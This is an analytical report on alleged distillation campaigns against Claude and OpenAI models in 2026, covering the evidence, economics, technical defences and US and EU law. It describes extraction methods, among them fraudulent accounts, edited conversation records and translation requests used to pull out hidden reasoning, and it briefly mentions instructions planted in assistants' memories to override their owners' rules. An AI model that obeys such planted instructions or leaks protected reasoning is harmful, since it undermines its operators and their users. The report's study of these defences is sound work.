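OpenEvidence accused a competitor of sending dozens of improper messages to the OpenEvidence chatbot. Anthropic has accused a competitor, the Chinese technology company Alibaba, of exchanging more than 151 million messages with Claude, a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models available). The alleged purpose was distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. Anthropic's terms forbid distillation, and the company doesn't sell Claude in China, citing national security.

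### What a copier saves

A language model first learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents, which gives it general knowledge. It then learns to solve problems, partly by imitating worked examples and partly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to a correct answer.

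A stronger model can supply much of what the later stages of training need. It can write worked examples, set new problems and mark answers, which would otherwise take experts' time. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to mark answers. The copying developer also benefits from its competitor's research without repeating the failed experiments.

The most valuable material to copy is usually the model's intermediate reasoning, because the copier's model learns more about how to solve a maths problem from the worked steps than from the answer alone.

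In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small models to solve maths problems using distillation, reinforcement learning, or distillation followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone for nearly every model, and the combination beat both.

The combination works because reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. In an invented example, a model tries each problem 16 times. If it solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, there is only a 0.2 per cent chance that any of the 16 will succeed, so it almost never has a success to learn from. If copied examples raise its success rate to one in 20, that chance is 56 per cent. The examples only need to make the model succeed occasionally, even if it is still not good at the task.

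A developer that copies a rival's model still needs computing power. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading US developers, says in its briefing *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that a copy's abilities depend partly on how many answers the copier obtains and partly on how much computing power it has for training. The copier also needs a model to start from and enough chips to serve its customers afterwards.

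A copier needs the original service to keep working well, as MiniMax's quick switch to the newest Claude suggested. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an even closer dependence, alleging that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's replies as their own models' work. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days. If so, an attack that took Claude offline would also have disrupted Moonshot's service.

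Such dependence is risky for the copier, because the requests it sends may reveal its customers' secrets and its own research plans to a competitor. Anthropic says that the forwarded requests included working passwords and internal documents from Chinese companies. It also says it saw Alibaba using Claude to develop the systems Alibaba uses to train its models.

### The 2026 disclosures

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and the model's reply. In June, it complained about Alibaba in a letter to US senators, citing a total of more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). Anthropic published much larger figures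 in September.

| Disclosure by Anthropic | Accused | Period, all in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | Not stated | 13m | – |
| February | Moonshot | Not stated | 3.4m | – |
| February | DeepSeek | Not stated | 150,000 | – |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8m | 640,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | 151m | 1.6m |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | 23m | 250,000 |
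| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1m | 860,000 |
| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4m | 200,000 |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so adding its figures would count some exchanges twice. The totals rose steeply during the year, but Anthropic was also improving its detection, which could account for part of the rise.

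Some of these exchanges did not produce new training examples. Anthropic says Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, used most of its requests in one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot saved at least some of the replies it had passed on to customers, but Anthropic doesn't say how many Moonshot used for training.

On 30 September, OpenAI reported a campaign to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. The company's account, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* for the news site CyberScoop, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign, there were 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the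 activity to people working for Moonshot, but was unsure whether all of the activity was connected.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy for developing AI, "not merely a supplement".

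### How strong the evidence is

To support its attributions, Anthropic says that technical details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, that it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and that the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted that company's published product plans. Other companies reportedly saw the same actors on their own systems. Such evidence could identify a culprit, but Anthropic has described it without publishing the records, so outsiders can't check it.

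OpenAI gives much less evidence. Johnson writes that the company "did not offer hard evidence" for its claim about Moonshot, and that it declined to tell CyberScoop more "for security reasons". The refusal is understandable, since publishing technical evidence could help the next copier avoid detection, but it means readers have to rely on OpenAI's word about a competitor.

The Chinese government rejected the American accusations against Moonshot and said China's AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). DeepSeek had faced similar suspicions about R1, the reasoning model that made it famous in 2025. Javaheri and colleagues note that DeepSeek's researchers and a news article in *Nature* later rebutted those suspicions, before the accusations resurfaced in 2026.

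Moonshot's replies concern Kimi K3, a very large model it released in July 2026. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, head of Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models and attributed its abilities to the company's own design changes. Moonshot says these changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning computing power into ability.

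Huang's denial does not rule out partial use of Claude, because a model can learn from millions of Claude's answers without being a copy of it. Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026) states in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied training K3 on data of this kind.

A White House official said that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, disputed this, according to *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Xia wrote that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a world record by building a frontier model in 15 days.

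That date for Fable is probably wrong, or refers to a later release. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026), Anthropic's letter about Alibaba, dated 10 June, came two days before Fable 5 "was restricted", so the model must already have been available by then. Moonshot therefore had about five weeks or more, which might be enough to use Fable's answers in the last stage of training but seems too short to build a model of K3's size from scratch.

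The advisory asserts that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train K3, but Anthropic's own account gives this accusation little support. Anthropic describes the campaigns it attributed to Chinese developers as aimed at its Opus models, and says that only one distillation case involved Fable. That case appears to be Zhipu's, since Anthropic describes Zhipu trying to copy Fable's computer security skills and giving up. Anthropic has not described Moonshot copying Fable, though it may have left some cases out, and the agencies may have had information that it lacked.

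### The advisory's dates

The advisory lists 12 models from which DeepSeek allegedly took training data for R1 and another model, V3, between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. At least eight of the 12 came out after both.

| Model on the advisory's list | Release | Available before R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
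| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

The two Gemini models on the list also came out after R1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not exist in mid-2025, when the alleged copying for R1 and V3 ended.

DeepSeek kept updating both models, so the advisory may refer to later versions, such as V3.2, released in December 2025. In that case the end date is wrong. The advisory also calls the original V3's reported training cost of $5.6m misleading because it excludes the cost of data from distillation, but most of the listed models could not have contributed to that version. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have, so DeepSeek may still have copied something before R1.

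Other entries are odd too. The advisory says MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. It also lists GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, but OpenAI had released that model's weights under a permissive licence, so training on its answers would normally be allowed.

These mistakes suggest that nobody checked the lists against release dates before publication, so the advisory's more specific claims are hard to rely on. The companies may still have copied the models.

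### The accusers' interests

Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it accuses of copying, and it wants the US government to restrict their access to advanced chips. It argues that their progress makes export controls look ineffective, but that much of this progress depends on copying American models. It adds that copying on this scale requires advanced chips, so the controls would limit copying too. If Anthropic is right, the developers' progress strengthens the case for export controls.

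The June letter renewed interest in such restrictions. Fortune (2026) reports that the letter could help a bill, then waiting in a congressional committee, on foreign companies' use of American technology through cloud computing. But Fortune also asked what the copying meant for Anthropic's planned public share sale. Telling investors that competitors can copy its product would mean admitting a weakness, so Anthropic also had a financial reason to stay silent.

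The government advisory may not be independent confirmation. OpenAI and Anthropic strongly supported the investigation behind it, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin that US companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

The companies on the other side of the debate also have commercial interests. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, which Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed, urging politicians not to confuse ordinary distillation with taking data without permission. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers of all kinds, and Hugging Face runs a website for sharing models. Meta released a model in August that it had trained partly by distillation. Microsoft's signature is more surprising because it owns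 part of OpenAI, but it also earns money by hosting other developers' models. The signatories did not deny that unlawful copying happens, and asked for narrow rules against it.

After the White House accused Moonshot, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. Brockman had a commercial reason to agree with the accusation, so his caution deserves some weight.

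### How much copying explains

The advisory infers from the size and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. The number of requests indicates how hard a company tried to copy, but it is weak evidence of how much its model improved. By Anthropic's figures, Alibaba sent Claude about eight times as many requests per day as Zhipu. Yet before K3, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the highest-scoring open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that others can run it) on a widely used index, according to Taboga. The comparison is rough because Alibaba may keep its strongest models private, but it does not suggest that the company that copies most gets the best model.

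There are better arguments for taking copying seriously. Anthropic reports that distillation in its own research greatly improved models at coding, reasoning and using software tools, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese developers make lasting gains from each generation of American models they distil. It thinks the timing matters because AI may soon speed up AI research, and a small gain now could then grow.

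*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers criticised the lack of evidence and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. According to 李, OpenAI's Dean Ball, who disliked K3's release for other reasons, conceded that distillation could not explain its performance. The White House also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. If it did, part of K3's strength could come from the computing power of those chips.

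Taboga gives a technical reason why copying may achieve less than it seems to. A model that imitates another learns what to do in situations that the original encountered. Once it makes a mistake, it may be in a situation that none of its examples covered, and it hasn't learned how to recover. If the chance of a mistake at each step is ε, and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in a task with *T* steps is

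1 − (1 − ε)*ᵀ*

If a copied model has a 1 per cent chance of making an error at each step, and the errors are independent, its chance of making at least one is about 10 per cent over ten steps and 63 per cent over a hundred. Copying should therefore work better for short questions than for long jobs such as writing a whole program.

Taboga's objection applies best to a developer that only imitates. Reinforcement learning weakens it, because the copier's model then trains on its own mistakes. Javaheri and colleagues found that combining imitation with reinforcement learning worked best, and a well-funded company would presumably use both. Their results fit an intermediate view, in which copied reasoning gives a developer a useful head start and its own training provides much of the remaining improvement.

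A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the copied data and once without. The accused companies could do this, but outsiders can't, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a model as large as K3.

### What copying costs and earns

The queries are cheap by the standards of AI development. Taboga lists Claude Opus 4.8 at $5 per million tokens that it reads and $25 per million that it writes. Anthropic does not say how long the exchanges were, so the estimates below assume that Claude wrote 2,000 tokens in each and read either 2,000 or 20,000. The higher figure is included because requests about large programs tend to be long.

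| | Exchanges, May to July | Bill for short requests | Bill for long requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 23m | $1.4m | $3.5m |
| Alibaba | 151m | $9.1m | $22.7m |

Either company may have paid less than the list price. By comparison, the computing used to train some older frontier models cost an estimated $79m (GPT-4) to $192m (Gemini 1.0 Ultra). A developer that copies a model saves only part of such a sum, because it still has to train its own model.

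A lead gained by copying a rival's model loses value quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given level of performance drops about 13-fold a year, or 19 per cent a month. If prices fall at the same rate, an ability that sells for $1 today will sell for 28 cents in six months and 8 cents in a year.

Moonshot's revenue in June 2026 was running at about $300m a year, or $25m a month. If its prices fell at Epoch AI's rate and it sold the same amount every month, it would take in $94m over six months instead of $150m. If half of that revenue were profit, copying would cover a $1.4m bill by raising revenue 3 per cent over those six months, or a $3.5m bill by raising it about 7 per cent. These figures leave out the costs of staff, extra training and any penalty.

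Sales volumes have been growing fast, which could make up for falling prices. Taboga estimates that the number of tokens passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose nearly eightfold between January and July 2026. A copied model could therefore earn more in its sixth month than in its first, although competitors would have had six months to catch up.

Investors may give a developer more reason to copy than customers do. Shortly after K3's release, Moonshot was reportedly planning to sell shares at a valuation of around $30bn. If copied data raised that valuation by just 1 per cent, the company's owners would gain $300m on paper, more than 80 times the higher estimate of Moonshot's bill. A short lead could be enough to produce this gain if it lasted until the sale.

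### Who loses when a rival catches up

Taboga finds that American share prices fell by similar amounts after the releases of R1 and K3, but different companies lost the most.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent company | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Zhipu | Not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
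| Anthropic, estimated from futures | – | −1.8% |
| OpenAI, estimated from futures | – | −5.0% |

DeepSeek said that it had trained its model very cheaply, so investors feared that AI developers would need fewer chips. Moonshot made no such claim about K3, a strong model sold at roughly frontier prices. K3 threatened companies that sold similar models and had little else to offer. Taboga contrasts these companies with the large American ones, which also have established customers, software built around their models, and the contracts and guarantees that businesses expect.

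Moonshot may have built K3 partly from Claude's answers, but investors seem to have expected other Chinese developers to lose more from it than Anthropic would. Unlike sabotage, copying can succeed without hurting the victim, because a copier may take most of its new business from companies it never copied. Anthropic has accused both of the biggest losers in this case, Zhipu and MiniMax, of copying Claude as well.

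The share prices are weak evidence. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July investors were also reacting to the war between the United States and Iran and to a wider fall in chip shares. The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI come from thinly traded bets on cryptocurrency exchanges. Taboga does not claim that either release caused the falls.

K3 also did not make the original models obsolete. It cost 35 per cent less than Claude Opus 4.8 and 57 per cent less than Fable 5 to run through a standard set of tests, but it was slower than either. CyberScoop quotes Moonshot as saying that K3 "still trails" Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Copying a model's abilities also does not provide the computing capacity needed to sell them, and within days of the release Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked the capacity to serve them.

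The share of OpenRouter's traffic that went to closed models from four American developers, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, fell from 62 per cent in January 2026 to 23 per cent in July. Their traffic still nearly tripled, because total traffic on OpenRouter grew so fast. OpenRouter attracts customers who switch easily, and the figures don't show how much of the rival developers' growth came from copying rather than from lower prices or better engineering.

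### Defences against distillation

A provider can try to make its answers less useful for training other models. One method, antidistillation sampling, does this by slightly altering what the model writes. Javaheri and colleagues tested it at three strengths, which reduced the original model's performance by 10, 30 and 86 per cent. All three made the copies worse at first. After reinforcement learning, copies trained on answers from the two milder versions were almost as good as one trained on unaltered answers. The strongest version did lasting damage to the copy, but only because it had ruined the original too. Even the mildest version would probably degrade the original model too much for a company to sell it.

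Providers also hide their models' full reasoning and show customers a summary. In tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, this gave little protection against copying. After reinforcement learning, a small model trained on material based on the summaries and answers performed about as well as one trained on the hidden reasoning.

Javaheri and colleagues say that all earlier studies they know of measured the copy straight after distillation, before any reinforcement learning. These include *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026), on copiers that adapt to a provider's defences, and evaluations by AI developers. Such tests could make a defence look much stronger than it would be against a company that kept training. But Javaheri and colleagues used models with at most three billion parameters for the combined training, roughly a thousandth of K3's size, and tested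 only maths. They expect the result to hold for larger models and other tasks but have not shown it.

Useful answers are hard to protect because they help honest customers and copiers in the same way. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, and so does a developer collecting proofs for training. If a provider left steps out, the mathematician might move to a competitor with weaker defences.

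According to Anthropic, its safeguards on Fable's answers about computer security led Zhipu to give up on copying those skills. Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and a model from another American company, because it judged their safeguards to be weaker. One provider's defences can therefore push a copier towards its competitors, which gives providers a reason to share information about attacks.

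The advisory recommends subtly altering answers to customers whom a provider suspects of distillation, but some of those customers may be honest. Suppose 1 per cent of accounts belong to copiers, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of honest accounts. Out of 100,000 accounts, it would flag 900 copiers and 990 honest customers, so more than half of those receiving worse answers would have done nothing wrong. The advisory says copiers test the quality of the answers to detect such countermeasures. Honest customers may not run such tests, and might never learn why the service had become unreliable.

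Javaheri and colleagues think that examining large groups of related requests is more promising, because a request for a proof looks suspicious only when it is one of ten thousand similar ones. Judging from public reports, they believe that providers have so far used this method mainly to identify copying campaigns afterwards. However, Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so detection can sometimes come early enough to be useful.

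A defence that only delays copying can still reduce what the copier earns. At Epoch AI's rate, an ability that reaches the market three months late sells for about half as much. If the provider releases a better model in the meantime, the copy loses further value, though the copier also gains a better model to copy.

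## Penalties, contracts and service design as deterrents

A defender can make an attack less profitable by raising the penalty or the chance of catching the attacker, or by reducing what the attacker gains. In the earlier example of two vendors, a fairly small change in any of these would turn the rival's $30,000 profit into a loss. Courts and legislators set most penalties, while providers and clients have more control over detection and how much an attack can achieve.

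### Computer-misuse law

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids getting information from a computer without permission or beyond the permission given. It also forbids deliberately damaging a computer by sending it code, commands or information. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) worked out how the Act would apply to someone who attacks a machine learning service from an ordinary user account.

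Some courts at the time held that a user who merely broke the terms of service had exceeded their permission, and others disagreed. Siva Kumar and colleagues expected the Supreme Court to side with the latter, and in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) it largely did. The Court ruled that a police officer who searched a database for money had not exceeded his access, because his job entitled him to use the database. The table gives the likely answers under this narrower reading.

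| Conduct | Unauthorised access? | Damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction through ordinary queries | No | No |
| Input manipulation | No | No |
| Poisoning through false feedback | No | Yes |
| Making a model do a task its owner never intended | No | Yes |
| Breaking in through a software flaw | Yes | Yes |

Prosecutors have also treated availability attacks as damage. On this analysis, most saboteurs risk prison under the Act (up to ten years for intentional damage), but a careful copier does not violate it.

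The table's answer on poisoning is less certain than it looks. Siva Kumar and colleagues assumed an attacker who sends false feedback to the service. If a company instead posts false text on its own website and a competitor's software collects it, a court might find that the company never sent the competitor anything.

Misleading a model is also hard to distinguish from damaging it. Siva Kumar and colleagues argue that a misleading input corrupts nothing, because the model gives one wrong answer but stays the same. Yet they think diverting a model to an unintended task impairs its integrity, although this doesn't change the model either. A hidden instruction that makes a chatbot ignore its owner's rules could count as either. The instructions Microsoft found companies planting in AI assistants' memories look more like damage, because they change stored data.

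A provider can strengthen its legal position by blocking a suspected rival and sending it a letter telling it to stay out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held that a company lost permission when it received such a letter, and that it violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to collect data. A victim can sue under the Act if it lost at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of investigating. That is probably why OpenEvidence put its own costs at well over $5,000.

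The European Union's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems leads to similar results. It requires member states to punish access that gets past a security measure, serious interference with a system, and unauthorised changes to stored data. A rival retailer would commit an offence by falsifying a supermarket's sales records, but probably not by buying goods to distort the sales figures, since the records would still be accurate.

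### Trade secrets and mass collection

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. US law forbids acquiring one by improper means, such as theft or deception. In a criminal case, a court can fine a company up to $5m or three times the value of the secret, whichever is greater. But the law allows anyone to study a product to find out how it works, which is called reverse engineering.

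Someone who copies a model by querying it can argue that this is reverse engineering. Lawyers Jennifer Kenedy and Jorden Rutledge, writing for Law Bulletin Media (2025), cite a 2012 ruling that reverse engineering does not become an improper means just because it breaks the terms of service. They find it unclear whether a manipulative question to a chatbot is more like taking a machine apart, which a competitor may do, or breaking in to steal the blueprints, which it may not.

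The best precedent for a provider is *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife sold access to a database of life insurance prices and also ran a website where anyone could get free quotes. A hacker working for its competitors used a program to collect more than 43 million quotes from the site. A lower court found no theft of a trade secret because every quote was public. In 2020, an appeals court disagreed, reasoning that Compulife had let people look up as many quotes as they could by hand, but a program could collect enough to rebuild much of the database. At ten seconds a quote, a person would have needed more than 13 years without a break to collect as many. In 2024, the same court upheld a finding that the competitors had misappropriated a trade secret.

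Companies that copy language models also send millions of automated requests, so the ruling may help providers. But Compulife's competitors obtained the actual prices in its database. A language model generates a new answer to each request, and a company that copies it ends up with a different model of similar ability. The ruling binds federal courts only in Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and most leading AI developers are based in California.

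Hiding a model's reasoning may improve a provider's legal position. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Will AI Upend IP?*, explain that courts usually give hidden parts of a product far more protection than features users can see. A provider that conceals the reasoning and blocks attempts to extract it can say that it took reasonable steps to keep the reasoning secret, but it would have little basis for claiming secrecy if it published the reasoning with every answer.

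European law offers limited help against copying. EU trade secret rules allow companies to study and test publicly available products. A separate database right forbids taking a substantial part of a database, and might have protected Compulife's prices. However, the EU's highest court has held that this right protects investment in gathering existing data, not in creating new data, so it probably doesn't cover a model's answers.

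### What a plaintiff must prove

xAI's failed lawsuit against OpenAI shows how much a victim must know before it sues. The engineer, Xuechen Li, had allegedly admitted taking xAI's secrets in order to bring them to OpenAI, and xAI sued both. In February 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI because xAI had not identified any misconduct by OpenAI itself, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports. It had only pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time.

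xAI asked for six more months to strengthen its claims, did not get them, and filed a new version in March. It now relied on what OpenAI had asked Li during recruitment. Lin dismissed that version in June and did not allow a third. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she found that asking a recruit about past projects is a routine part of hiring and does not amount to encouraging theft.

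A plaintiff therefore needs facts that connect the rival company, not just one of its employees, to the taking or use of the secret. It needs these facts at the start, because a court usually orders a defendant to hand over internal documents only after the complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. A provider has one advantage over xAI because its logs record every query. But the logs identify only an account, and the provider must still show that a competitor was behind it.

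### Unfair competition and antitrust

Laws on unfair competition can apply to sabotage that involves neither hacking nor secrets. US companies can sue a competitor for false advertising, which could cover fake customer reviews of a rival's forecasting software. German law forbids deliberately obstructing a competitor, and other European countries have their own rules.

Sabotage by a dominant company can also break antitrust law, under which US courts triple the damages. In *Conwood v. United States Tobacco*, the defendant sold about three-quarters of the moist snuff in the United States. Its salespeople removed a smaller competitor's display racks from shops and threw them away, and gave shopkeepers misleading sales figures to get them to stock less of the competitor's snuff. A jury set the damages at $350m, which the court tripled to $1.05bn, and an appeals court upheld the award in 2002.

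The misleading figures resemble an attack by a client's rival, except that they misled shopkeepers directly rather than a forecasting model. A dominant software vendor could face the same kind of claim if it fed false data to a competitor's model to drive that competitor out of the market. Small companies do not face this risk. The appeals court also stressed that isolated misconduct does not break antitrust law unless it has a significant and lasting effect on competition as a whole. A single outage at one vendor would rarely have that effect.

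The European Union bans abuse of a dominant position and can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide sales. For a company with sales of $10bn, the maximum fine is $1bn, or 200 times the $5m fine in the two-vendor example. The ban is the strongest legal deterrent in this area, but it applies to very few companies.

### Attackers abroad

A US judgment has little effect on a company that has no property in the country. In *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024), an appeals court let Motorola recover trade-secret damages for Hytera's worldwide sales because the Chinese company had promoted the products at US trade shows. A developer that copies a model and sells the result only in China may have no such link to the United States, although its queries to American servers might be enough. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a Washington think tank, doubts that existing US law is adequate against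 coordinated, state-affiliated copying.

Congress has considered sanctions instead. In April 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 43–0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. According to Legisletter's *H.R. 8283*, the State Department would publish the names of companies that had run extraction campaigns in the past year, and officials would have to decide within 210 days whether to put each one on the Entity List, an export blacklist that restricts what US companies may supply. The president could also use emergency economic powers against offenders, according to Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026).

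Four senators from both parties introduced a similar bill in August, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*. Both bills concern foreign adversaries that copy closed American models. They would not apply to an American company that copied a domestic competitor's model, or to sabotage.

Neither bill seems to have become law by early December. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress in mid-November to pass the House version. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. IAPS argues that the government already has the power to do so. A Senate draft of the annual defence bill would stop the Defense Department from buying models from ten named Chinese developers,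 or models derived from theirs, whether or not those developers had copied anyone.

The threat of being put on the Entity List may deter less than it appears to. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, when the US government accused it of helping China's military, and Anthropic says that Zhipu was copying Claude in the summer of 2026. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to add three export bills to the defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Chinese developers would lose access to those chips whether or not they had copied anyone, so a later threat to cut them off would deter them less. The bills could still make copying less profitable, because copiers need chips for training.

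In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the government's plans would worry Chinese developers. A public list might matter more to a company that wants foreign investors or customers, such as Moonshot when it was reportedly planning to sell shares.

### Terms that forbid competing use

Providers can set their own rules by contract. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid using its services to develop competing products, and specifically mention training AI models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the clause "absurdly broad" and argues that it could restrict any kind of AI research. Read literally, the clause might bar a supermarket chain from using Claude to build its own demand forecaster.

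US courts generally enforce terms that a customer has clicked to accept, and a contract claim can succeed where a hacking claim fails. The data company hiQ collected public profiles from LinkedIn, and in 2022 an appeals court said this probably was not hacking. A lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), by contrast, another judge refused to let X, formerly Twitter, use its terms to stop a company from copying public posts, because that would have given X something like copyright over material it did not own. AI providers could face the same objection, because US copyright protects only work with a human author and providers' terms usually give customers whatever rights exist in the models' answers.

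A provider that wins a breach of contract claim may still recover little, because contract law normally compensates for losses rather than punishing the breach. The copier has paid for its queries, so the provider would have to show how many customers it lost to the copy and how much of the copy's success came from the provider's answers. A contract also binds only those who accept it. A developer that buys answers from a reseller, or trains on answers that other people have posted online, may never have agreed to the provider's terms.

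The stronger objection is that these terms restrict lawful competition. Many companies study competitors' products before they design their own. If every leading provider adopts the same clause, a new developer is not allowed to use any of the best tools to build an alternative. The argument for the clause is that a provider that couldn't stop competitors from copying its model might spend less on developing the next one. Courts have not settled whether a dominant provider would break antitrust law by imposing such a clause.

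Siva Kumar and colleagues think that broad terms mostly deter researchers who test models for weaknesses, since they read the terms and worry about them, while a determined attacker ignores them. The Center for Data Innovation has a related complaint about the House bill. The bill relies heavily on breaches of providers' terms to define extraction, so a private company could expand the conduct that leads to government sanctions by rewriting its own contract.

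### Catching the attacker

A provider can verify customers' identities before giving them access. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* recommends closer checks on student, security researcher and start-up accounts, which copiers have exploited. These customers are also the least able to produce company records or wait for approval.

Usage limits are a weak defence by themselves. If all the accounts in the Alibaba campaign that Anthropic reported in June were active throughout, they averaged only about 26 requests a day each, which a busy programmer might easily exceed. To catch such a campaign, a provider has to recognise that the accounts are connected. The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. Google says it recognised a campaign of more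 than 100,000 prompts while it was still under way.

The agencies also want providers to share reports, since a copier can spread its requests over several services so that no provider sees the whole campaign. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory doesn't specify who would organise this or what legal protection participants would have. Competitors that agree to turn away the same customer could face an antitrust complaint. A company could also misuse a shared list, as companies have misused complaints to marketplaces, by reporting an honest competitor to cut it off from every leading model.

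A provider may have little reason to look for copiers, because copiers are paying customers. According to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens by turning them away. At the list prices for Claude Opus 4.8, each trillion tokens would bring in $5m to $25m.

### Making copying less useful

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported that new measures to protect Claude's hidden reasoning had reduced the data that copiers collected by around 90 to 99 per cent. 许 reports that a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent on a programming test, compared with 71.8 per cent for one trained on summaries. Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could close such a gap, at least for small models and maths problems.

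According to 许, Anthropic stopped new accounts from editing conversation records, which copiers had done to make Claude reveal its reasoning. 许 says the company added software that detects requests for the reasoning, including requests to translate it. It also tightened the limits on accounts that kept trying and began charging for blocked requests.

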